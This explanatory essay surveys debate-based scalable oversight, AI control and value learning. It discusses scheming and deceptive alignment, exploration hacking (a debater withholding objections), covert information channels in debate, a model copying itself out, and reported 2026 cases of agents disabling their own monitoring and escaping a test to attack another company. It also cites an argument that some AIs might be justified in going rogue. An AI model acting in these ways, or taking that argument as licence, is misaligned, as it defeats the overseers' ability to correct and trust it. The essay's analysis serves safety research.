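Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe iterated amplification as a cycle that starts with a person and some weak AI assistants. The person breaks a hard task into easier ones, hands them to the assistants, and combines the results. Together they can do things neither could do alone. Developers then train a new AI to match the combined performance, and this stronger AI supplies the assistants for the next round. The hope is that every ability of the later systems can be traced back to a person's supervision.

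Weak-to-strong generalisation relies on the model, rather than its supervisor, to overcome the supervisor's mistakes. A person labels examples of a task, getting some wrong, and developers train a more capable model on those labels. The model might copy the mistakes, or it might infer what the person intended and do better. According to Dung and Mai, Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that strong models outperformed their weak supervisors, though not on every task. The effect grew when training also encouraged the strong model to be confident in its own predictions. This method doesn't correct the labels, so by itself it gives nobody a way to tell whether a particular answer is right.

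Debate addresses the scores directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge only has to settle the last point, without comparing every beach and flight. All the possible arguments form an enormous tree, and the debate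 follows a single branch. If both debaters are strong, they will have chosen the branch that matters. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is better from one game between them.

All this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They support it with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In place of the human judge, they use a program that can only do fairly quick calculations. Alone, this judge can answer problems in the class P. If one AI proposes solutions for it to check, it can also handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can handle PSPACE, which includes everything a computer can work out with a reasonable amount of memory, however long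 it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can do this. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. But Bob has to know which count is false, and the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

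### Arguments that nobody can refute

Alice, a dishonest debater, can exploit the limits on what her opponent Bob can compute. Suppose she claims that a certain number is prime, when it is the product of two very large primes. Bob can run a fast test which shows that the number is not prime. Alice then divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains none. One of these claims must be false, but to say which, Bob would have to find a factor, and a widely used form of encryption relies on this being impractical. Alice can't identify the false claim either, although both debaters know that there is one.

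Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. A judge who refused to trust any long argument whose steps are hard to check would also reject many honest ones. Obfuscation also arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments by Beth Barnes.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making a debater write out the whole argument. The opponent points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task, so a person could supervise a model that drafts contracts by judging a fixed number of sentences in each one. But the complete argument must exist in a form that patient people could have checked. A debater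 defending a large program would have to document why every piece of it works.

Debate can require very little work from the judge. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that a judge needs to read only 23 bits for a calculation with about a million elementary steps. The proof again assumes all-powerful debaters, who could find the flaw in any obfuscated argument, so it shows how little a judge might need to read but not how reliable the judging would be with realistic debaters.

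Prover-estimator debate, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), changes the critic's task. Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob now estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick an estimate to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low. They debate that part in the same way, and continue until they reach something a person can judge.

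Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little by obfuscating.

The theorem shows that an honest Bob can, on average, stop a dishonest Alice from winning, though he needs computing power comparable to hers. It also shows that an honest Alice can win if she can answer every part of her own argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, serious flaws in a tenth of the studies would not overturn the majority. An argument that fails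 when any one of its many steps is slightly doubtful is much less stable. Alice loses if she has only unstable arguments for a true claim, so the protocol gives up some usefulness for safety. An earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem that three of the preprint's authors later found and fixed.

### What correct scores leave open

For this agenda, full success means that every output submitted for judgement, whether an answer, a program, a plan or a single action, receives the correct score. None of the theorems guarantee this much, since a debate can only expose flaws that a debater can find or at least suspect. But the score applies to the work, not to the motives behind it. Otherwise, developers could submit the sentence "this model has no hidden aims" and learn whether it was true, and oversight would include interpretability by definition.

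If people could correctly judge work beyond their own ability, training would never reward a model for fooling its judge, which is a problem Christiano worries about. This would come close to solving outer alignment, but would leave open whose judgement counts as correct.

Correct judgments of a model's work would not determine what the model does when nobody is scoring it. The maze agent that learned to seek red things got perfect scores in training, and those scores were correct because it did reach the door. A deceptively aligned model would also deserve its scores, since its work during training really is good, so better judges would have no reason to mark it down.

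A model can also influence which of its abilities are judged, because training reinforces only what it tries. Suppose a debater knows a decisive objection to its opponent's argument but doesn't want people to learn of it. If it never raises the objection, no judge can reward it for doing so, and training doesn't correct its silence. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The opponent may be another copy of the same model, with the same reason to stay silent.

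Finally, the judge answers only the questions it is asked. A research paper might contain nothing false and still mislead through what it emphasises. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this problem. A debater can often win with many different arguments, and can choose among them to serve some other purpose. In the paper's model, the debater shifts its probability estimates by amounts too small to make it lose, and the shifts carry information about a matter the judge was never asked to assess. Each round conveys little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for persistent discrepancies across rounds reduces the debater's freedom to do this but does not eliminate it. This is a theoretical possibility, and the paper does not show that any real model uses such a channel.

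### A safety case built on debate

The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to work out what else would be needed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where people plan to use it.

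One copy of the model answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results. Debate continues on every answer and action while the model is in use, and the company regularly retrains the model on the results. A checker version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

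The argument that this arrangement is safe rests on four claims. Better oversight would fully establish only one of them.

| Claim | Would correct scores establish it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible | No | Evidence that the agent is not holding back, and that training can find the best strategy |
| An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases | Yes | Nothing more, because this is what scalable oversight is meant to deliver |
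| The error rate stays low while the agent is in use | Partly | Frequent retraining, in a setting where errors can wait for it |
| An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | No | Containment, regular resets and limits on what the agent can reach |

The claim about correct answers is hard to establish today. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and has people judge each one. They would have to show that real debates reach nearly the same verdicts as this process, and that its verdicts would be true. Obfuscated arguments could lead real debates to different verdicts. The imaginary process could itself reach false verdicts if judges share a bias, or if a debater uses a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, so that no single part looks wrong. Full success would remove all these problems.

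Correctly judging an agent's work would not show that the agent had been trying its best. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap and say they don't know how to close it. One idea is to keep the agent fixed and train an opponent further to beat it. If the agent's rewards barely fall, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues also strongly expect to need new methods for examining the model's internals, which would make their argument depend on progress in interpretability.

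The claim about harm depends on how many bad actions the agent takes in one run. If it takes 10,000 actions and one in a thousand is bad, about ten will be bad. If successful sabotage takes fifty, the run is very likely safe. The calculation fails if bad actions can build up across runs, which is why the company resets the data centre. Resets may not be enough, because copies of the same model might make matching choices without communicating. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is the worst one available to the agent, and they acknowledge that this part of their argument resembles control.

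The debate sketch, a proposed alignment safety case, concludes that its overall argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from practice in older safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Many alignment safety cases only justify a finished system. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which covers both training and deployment, but the sketch focuses on one kind of harm and leaves the others to further arguments.

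### When one mistake is too many

The company can tolerate some errors because it can correct them in time. Christiano calls such a setting low-stakes. No single decision or small group of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system may behave badly for a while in an unfamiliar situation, but its scores fall and training corrects it.

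Christiano also gave a formal version. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the delay before retraining (counted in decisions), and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to around ρk√T. The average loss per decision is then around ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simpler learning problems, and Christiano expected something similar to hold for neural networks.

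In a high-stakes setting, ρ is so large that the bound gives no reassurance. The server model needs to copy itself elsewhere only once. A judge can give that action the lowest possible score, and training can make the model less likely to repeat it, but the copy will already be running. Buhl and colleagues accept that their last two claims fail in such settings, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably operate in them.

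Andrew Critch has calculated how demanding these settings can be. Suppose AI systems perform an operation a million times, and a single failure could mean human extinction. If each operation is safe with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is p raised to the millionth power. For that chance to reach just 55%, p has to be about 99.99994%, or roughly six failures in ten million operations. If p is 99.9999%, the chance drops to about 37%.

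Copies of one model probably share flaws, so they would tend to fail together. This improves the odds of getting through all million operations unharmed but makes the bad case worse. Even so, testing could hardly establish that the failure rate was low enough. Developers would need about five million independent trials without a single failure to be 95% confident of it, and the trials would have to resemble real use closely enough that a deceptive model couldn't tell the difference.

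Correct scores would help more if they came before the model acted. Buhl and colleagues suggest having the model propose many candidate actions and debating them before it carries one out. If developers could do this for every action, the server model's attempt to copy itself would get a low score and never happen. But developers would still need control to ensure that the model couldn't act without submitting its actions first.

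### How well judges do now

Recent experiments fall well short of producing correct scores, though some gains are substantial. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments with people, with 507 judges across five studies. The debates were about scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Each person judged one debate.

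People's judgements were correct 41.3% of the time before they read a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. When a single AI argued for one answer, which might be false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Combining several people's verdicts by weighted voting worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The improvement is encouraging, but guessing between two statements would be correct 50% of the time.

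Debate helped AI judges less consistently. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, but the drop was not statistically significant. This inconsistency matters because people cannot judge every debate. Irving and colleagues expected to train models to predict human verdicts and to have those models do most of the judging.

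*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more specific account of when debate helps AI judges. A strong model wrote solutions to programming problems or abstract visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each one, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with letting the strong model argue for its solution unopposed, debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

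The gains came mostly from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have accepted. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairings that failed, the judge often just summarised the critic's objections. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique. Elasky and colleagues used tasks with known answers to measure accuracy. They have not shown that the same conditions apply where nobody can check the answer, which is where people need oversight most.

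Weak judges may do better if the AIs cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but reduced them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger groups. The best method may therefore change as the gap between judge and debater grows.

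*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how often oversight succeeds when the overseen system is stronger than its overseer. It measured the gap in Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. At that gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in detecting backdoors in code and 9.4% in wargames. The rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger still.

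All these results concern debates between existing models. Training models to win debates could improve their arguments or teach them to exploit the judge, and Carro and colleagues cite evidence of both from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback. Reward hacking means earning high scores without doing what the designers wanted. Wells and colleagues improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning with a weaker AI judge, but their debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Full success would rule out such exploitation, because the judge would always give the correct score.

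### The six test failures

These verdicts assume that developers can get a correct score for any work they submit, and that they train on those scores.

| Test failure | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aims | Reduced | Training no longer rewards deceiving the judge, so it creates fewer bad aims. But the server model's test results are already perfect, and it copies itself before a score can change anything. |
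| Wrong target | Reduced | The health service can score each referral decision on whether it helps patients, so it no longer needs a crude figure such as the length of the waiting list. It still has to ask that question. |
| Harmful orders | Untouched | The general decides what the judge should assess, and his military AI carries out the coup very well. |
| A careless rival | Untouched | The rival may adopt better scoring because it produces more capable models, and still skip the checks on what they do unscored. |
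| Gradual displacement | Untouched | Each decision that people hand over gets a good score on its own merits, and nobody submits the combined effect for judgement. |
| Unnoticed errors | Reduced | A correct score would expose the flaw if developers asked whether the safety test could miss a dangerous successor. It would not if they asked only whether the test ran as designed. |

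## If untrusted models could be used without serious harm, what would remain?

The safety case built on debate also needed containment, because even a perfect judge cannot undo what a model has already done. Proponents of control start from that need and ask how an organisation could get useful work from a model even if the model were working against the organisation's safeguards.

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024), by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, describes two defences against scheming, which is roughly deceptive alignment in pursuit of power. The first is alignment, which means trying to ensure that models aren't scheming, and the second is control, which means trying to ensure that they couldn't succeed if they were. If an organisation uses both, both would have to fail for scheming to cause a catastrophe. Greenblatt and Shlegeris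 compare control to ordinary corporate security. A company can't be certain all its employees are loyal, so it tries to limit the damage a disloyal one could do.

They thought control was easier to check than alignment because it depends on what a model can do rather than on its goals. They thought no existing technique could rule out that a well-behaved model was only pretending to be aligned. They didn't expect certainty from control either. They would guess that the true chance of catastrophe from a scheming model was between 5% and 20% even if an organisation's tests put it below 1%, because the tests could be flawed.

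### What success would cover

Full success would remove that uncertainty. No model up to a certain capability would cause a catastrophe against the organisation's wishes when deployed inside the controlled organisation. Success would also have to include getting useful work from the models, because the organisation could achieve safety alone by switching them off.

This guarantee holds only up to some level of capability, because control depends on trusted staff and trusted weaker AIs. If the strongest model is too far ahead of both, the organisation has to restrict it until it is hardly worth using, or give up the guarantee. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore focus on controlling the first AIs that could substantially reduce the risk from later ones, for example by speeding up safety research. For more capable AIs, they expect developers to need alignment or some other method that doesn't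 depend on the capability gap being small.

The guarantee also covers only the organisation's own models. If a rival doesn't use control, its models could still harm the rival or anyone else.

The models would keep whatever aims they had. A model that would escape if it could may still try to after years of working without incident, so an organisation has to stay vigilant for as long as it uses the model. In the dialogue *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?* (2024), Greenblatt said he was "pretty scared" of a laboratory whose staff confused control with alignment and stopped being careful.

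In Carlsmith's scheme, control handles the alignment problem without solving it. His definition of a solution would allow an AI's motives to be left alone, as control does. But a solution also requires performance that control partly gives up, because control may mean keeping the strongest models away from work that nobody can oversee. If control works only for models below superintelligence, and everyone stops there, people have avoided the problem.

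### Wentworth's objection

*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) argues that control would do little to improve humanity's chances even if it worked. Wentworth expects developers to build AI of roughly human ability that can greatly speed up research, and then superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower people unless somebody first solves some hard technical problems. He considers 2–20% a reasonable estimate of the chance of successful scheming in the first stage, but thinks most of the danger comes in the second.

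The early AI's main job is therefore to solve the problems posed by the later one, and Wentworth expects it to fail even without sabotage. In his scenario, a laboratory asks the early AI how to align a superintelligence, and it produces what he calls slop, which looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The laboratory can't test the answer by building a superintelligence, because a failed test could be fatal. It believes it has solved the problem, builds the superintelligence, and discovers the mistake too late.

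He describes several variations. The AI might flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. The researchers might ask it to attack its own proposal and be reassured by the result, because an argument that sounds good to them is easier to find than a real solution. Or somebody might correctly conclude that the AI isn't scheming, but its research could still be wrong. Control would not help in any of these cases, because there is no deliberate subversion to prevent.

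A commenter asked whether developers could test the AI on problems with checkable answers. Wentworth replied that the same AI could make real breakthroughs in other fields while producing slop about alignment. Training rewards correct answers where people can check them, but elsewhere it can reward answers that appeal to the evaluators' biases. The mathematical results that Christiano pointed to in 2026 fit Wentworth's prediction about breakthroughs in other fields. Fully successful scalable oversight would remove the incentive to appeal to evaluators' biases, but control would leave it in place.

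Wentworth also found that the task would be harder in a future with more than two stages. The first generation of AI would have to get the second to solve the problems of the third, and so on up to superintelligence. Control can stop a generation from sabotaging this work, but it can't make that generation do the work well.

### What control researchers reply

Shlegeris called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, and said that getting good research from an AI that isn't scheming is a separate problem. But he was not persuaded that control should receive less than about 20% of the effort spent on safety research. He argued that if an early system escaped or massively sabotaged research, the harm could be severe enough to make prevention worthwhile on almost any view of what comes later. For example, an escaped AI might push developers into building a superintelligence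 they couldn't control when they would otherwise have waited.

He added that control would also stop some harm from models that aren't scheming. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers a possible example from October, when OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring.

Another commenter on Wentworth's post made up numbers for the two stages: a 10% risk of catastrophe in the first and 99% in the second. Suppose a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving whichever stage it is spent on. Without the money, the chance of surviving both stages is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Spending it on control halves the first risk and raises the chance to 0.95%. Spending it on alignment lowers the second risk to 98% and raises the chance to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both were worth billions of dollars,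 but on these figures spending on alignment raises the chance of survival eighteen times as much.

That ratio depends on the model's assumptions. If the two stages were equally dangerous, the two investments would be worth the same. The model also assumes that a billion dollars goes equally far in both fields, but Greenblatt and Shlegeris think control is more tractable. It treats the stages as independent too, although sabotage in the first could ruin research needed in the second. If early scheming is likely and hard to prevent by other means, control is worth much more than these figures indicate. Wentworth expects early scheming to be unlikely or comparatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Eight months after the post, Wentworth wrote that they had identified this disagreement but never debated it.

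Other defenders argue that control gives researchers more time to work on alignment, because the world stays more stable if early systems can't escape or cause disasters. Critics reply that companies will also use controlled AIs to build superintelligence faster, so alignment research may not catch up. Shlegeris answered that the same objection applies to anything that gives developers more options at that stage, though he added that this didn't make the objection wrong. One critic replied that it applies to most alignment plans that don't include a pause. Greenblatt thought that seriously restricting the growth of AI systems would be better if it were feasible. So the extra time is only useful if something else stops developers from using it to build more powerful models.

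### Catching a model in the act

Control may also produce evidence that models are dangerous. Greenblatt and Shlegeris count it as a success when an organisation catches a model trying to cause a catastrophe, because they think this would make people much more willing to shut such models down until they had a credible solution. One critic feared that if control prevents minor disasters, people might never become alarmed enough to act before someone builds a model that control can't contain.

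Events in 2026 give some support to both. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August to pause some training of its newest models, weeks after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The misbehaviour did lead to a pause, but only after the models had escaped a test and harmed another company. A second case is closer to what control researchers hope for. OpenAI found problems with an unreleased model it was using internally and took it down for further testing, even though this slowed its work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), welcomed the decision but thought it bad news that such a step counted as good news. He also warned that a company that patches one problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb".

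Neither case shows what would happen if the evidence warranted a long and expensive halt. OpenAI described its August pause as temporary, and no rival had to join it.

### Who decides to trust the successor?

Control is meant to be temporary, so its proponents need a way to stop depending on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pressed Greenblatt on this in their dialogue, saying that control by itself lets people become richer until the models get too capable and the safeguards fail.

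Greenblatt suggested several options. People could use controlled AIs to build successors trustworthy enough to be given full power, or to develop methods for controlling or aligning somewhat stronger systems. They could work with governments, using the advantage that controlled AIs give them, to prevent anyone from building more powerful AIs for a long time. Or they could try approaches such as emulating human brains, though he doubted that AIs of this level could speed those up enough. He acknowledged that all of these options would leave some problems for later AIs to solve.

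Habryka distrusted the general idea of building very powerful AIs first and then working out what to do with them. Greenblatt agreed that developers need a plan in advance and said it would be embarrassing not to have one.

One defender of control, replying to Wentworth's post, favoured a handover to AIs that are not superintelligent but are capable and trustworthy enough to replace everyone who works on safety. People would have to decide whether a particular AI deserved this trust, and control wouldn't show whether it did. A model that has worked under strict controls for a year without incident may be trustworthy, or it may never have had an opportunity to misbehave that was worth taking. Better controls make the record less informative, because a scheming model has no reason to act when it can't succeed. People would need other evidence for trusting the model, such as an examination of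 its internals.

Controlled models would probably also do much of the work of building the successor, and it is unclear whether a misaligned one would try to do it well. It might hold back on safety research, where poor work is harder to measure than in capabilities research. But a successor that nobody knows how to align could be as dangerous to the misaligned model as to people, which would give the model a reason to help. Commenters on Wentworth's post raised both possibilities but didn't settle which was more likely. If control fully succeeded, the model couldn't sabotage the work, but developers would still have to judge whether the work was right.

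### Confining systems that might have interests

One commenter on Wentworth's post, who wanted a pause alongside control, called it a "potential moral horror" to subject misaligned AIs to surveillance and forced labour on a vast scale. The commenter would accept some of that horror to save the world, but not if the plan was unlikely to work. A control researcher sympathised, but replied that the actual techniques seem wrong only if it is wrong to frustrate an AI's desire to take over.

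That reply is persuasive for a model whose only thwarted wish is to seize power, but it doesn't cover a model that doesn't want to do the work. Greenblatt thought it "decently evil" to use AIs that really don't want to work for people, and he wanted to get their consent through some kind of deal. He also suggested a welfare department that would ask AIs about their preferences. But an organisation uses control because it can't trust what a model says it wants, and a model that can't leave is in a poor position to refuse a deal.

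Carlsmith writes that if AIs are moral patients (beings whose interests matter for their own sake), then controlling them means confining, monitoring and altering workers who have no pay or rights, and deleting them when convenient. He thinks some AIs might be justified in going rogue. He still works on preventing this, because he is betting that it is better for people to have the ability to prevent it than to lack it. He does not claim to have answered when they may use that ability.

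This objection would become more pressing if control succeeded, because organisations could then keep unwilling systems at work indefinitely without fearing the consequences.

### The six test failures

These verdicts assume that a careful organisation can use any model below the ceiling and that no such model can cause a catastrophe there by acting against the organisation's wishes.

| Test failure | Effect | Reason |
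|---|---|---|
| Hidden aims | Reduced | The server model cannot copy itself elsewhere, but it still wants to. A more capable successor with the same aims might succeed. |
| Wrong target | Untouched | The health service's model is doing its assigned job. It causes harm through many ordinary decisions, none of which is an attempt at sabotage. |
| Harmful orders | Untouched | The general is the one in control, and the safeguards make his military AI more dependable. |
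| A careless rival | Untouched | The rival doesn't use the safeguards. Cheaper methods might persuade some rivals to adopt them, but cannot oblige them to. |
| Gradual displacement | Untouched | The AIs never disobey. Institutions may hand over decisions sooner if they can safely use systems that they don't trust. |
| Unnoticed errors | Untouched | The model that designs the faulty safety test is honest. Control would stop it from planting a flaw on purpose, but not from making a mistake. |

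## If AI learned exactly what people value, what would remain?

Control doesn't change a model's aims, so an organisation has to keep safeguards in place for as long as it uses the model. Proponents of value learning hope to make those safeguards unnecessary by giving the AI aims that people would endorse.

The phrase "value learning" covers three separate achievements: the AI must know what people value, it must be motivated by that knowledge, and the values must be those of the right people. The server model with hidden aims has the knowledge without the motivation. It passes its tests because it knows what its developers want to see. A military AI that had learned a general's values and cared about nothing else would have both knowledge and motivation, but not the right people's values, so it would help him carry out his coup.

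Most of the theory is about knowing what people value. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) is about motivation, and its goal is much more modest than getting an AI to love human values. Carlsmith wants to control an AI's motives well enough that it doesn't go rogue even when it could get away with it. The first of his four steps is to get the AI to follow instructions when it couldn't get away with going rogue. Full success for value learning is more ambitious, because the AI would know what people value and act on it everywhere, even where nobody could stop it from doing otherwise.

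### Inferring values from choices

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A machine that copied a driver would repeat the driver's wrong turns, but one that worked out where the driver was trying to go could take a better road.

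This inference requires an assumption about how well people choose. Early methods assumed that people choose perfectly. Many later ones assume that people are "noisily rational", which means that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. If one option is worth one unit more than another, a person is about 2.7 times as likely to pick it, so small mistakes are common and large ones are rare. But people also repeat the same mistakes, and a method that models only random errors will treat a repeated mistake as a preference.

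Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could learn people's mistakes and preferences together. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and bad habits. The machine observes only the behaviour, p(R), and has to recover both p and R from it.

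Suppose a man buys cigarettes every morning and throws the packet away every evening. At least five pairs fit.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To stop smoking | Sensibly, except in the morning, when a craving defeats him |
| To buy a packet every morning and throw it away every evening | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores what he wants |
| To avoid doing exactly what he does | As badly as possible, every time |
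| To go on smoking | Against his own interests, except in the morning, when a craving happens to serve them |

Most people would accept the first row and find the rest absurd. A machine without that intuition can't settle the matter by watching for longer, because all five pairs predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if the machine can already predict everything the person will do, any reward function is still compatible with what it knows, given a suitable planner. They also draw on an earlier theorem about regret, which is the value a machine loses compared with the best it could have done. The theorem shows that whatever the machine does, some reward function would make its regret at least half the largest regret possible.

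Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when they have too many, makes things worse here. One measure of a pair's simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every pair must contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour. The second, third and fourth rows contain that and almost nothing else, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fifth row is the first with two minus signs added, one on the reward and one on the planner, so it is about as simple as the first, but a machine that accepted it would help him smoke.

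The first row is probably more complicated than the behaviour itself, because it must also specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to include thousands of facts like this. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the first row is more complicated, but do not prove it. Their other results depend on describing the pairs in a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody knows how to define "reasonable" exactly.

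They conclude that the machine needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as choosing well. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Asking the man whether he wants to stop doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because his answer is more behaviour, and believing it means making a normative assumption, though usually a good one.

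Language models may have an advantage here, because they learn from enormous amounts of text in which people explain and criticise each other's choices. That would let them predict the common verdict on the smoker. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. If we assume that an AI has learned exactly what people value, we also assume that somebody chose which of these judgements it should trust.

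### Letting people teach

Inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as someone to watch. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot act as partners. Both receive the reward given by the human's reward function, which only the human knows at the start.

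This changes how both should behave. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out that the human has a reason to show what she wants through her actions, because a robot that understands her will be more useful. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a person who wants a certain dish sometimes does best to wait. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but when a robot is watching, reaching for an ingredient could suggest the wrong recipe. A robot that assumed she was cooking alone would misread her pause.

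Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person who acts as if she were alone can do worse than one who teaches the AI. They also showed that finding the best joint behaviour is equivalent to a known kind of planning problem, in which a single agent has to act without seeing part of the situation, in this case what the human wants.

An assistance game still has the smoker's problem, because the robot needs to know how the human's actions relate to her wishes. But it gives the robot a reason to ask her what she wants and to keep treating its estimate of her values as incomplete. This uncertainty could also affect whether it lets her turn it off.

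### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the smallest version of this question. A robot is considering an action. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants what is best for the human but may be unsure whether the action would be good for her.

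Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows the action's value and always chooses correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

If she chooses wrongly one time in ten, she allows a good action nine times in ten and a bad action once in ten. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = 5, which is still the best choice. But if the robot becomes certain that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 9, because she would stop the good action one time in ten.

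| What the robot believes | How the human chooses | Act at once | Switch itself off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −10 | Always correctly | 2 | 0 | **6** |
| The same | Wrongly one time in ten | 2 | 0 | **5** |
| The same | By tossing a coin | **2** | 0 | 1 |
| Certain of +10 | Wrongly one time in ten | **10** | 0 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a robot facing a perfectly rational human never loses by deferring, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Its gain over its next-best option is the smaller of the expected benefit the human would allow and the expected harm she would prevent. Here those are 6 and 4, so the robot gains 4. A robot that is certain of the action's value should defer only if the human never makes a mistake.

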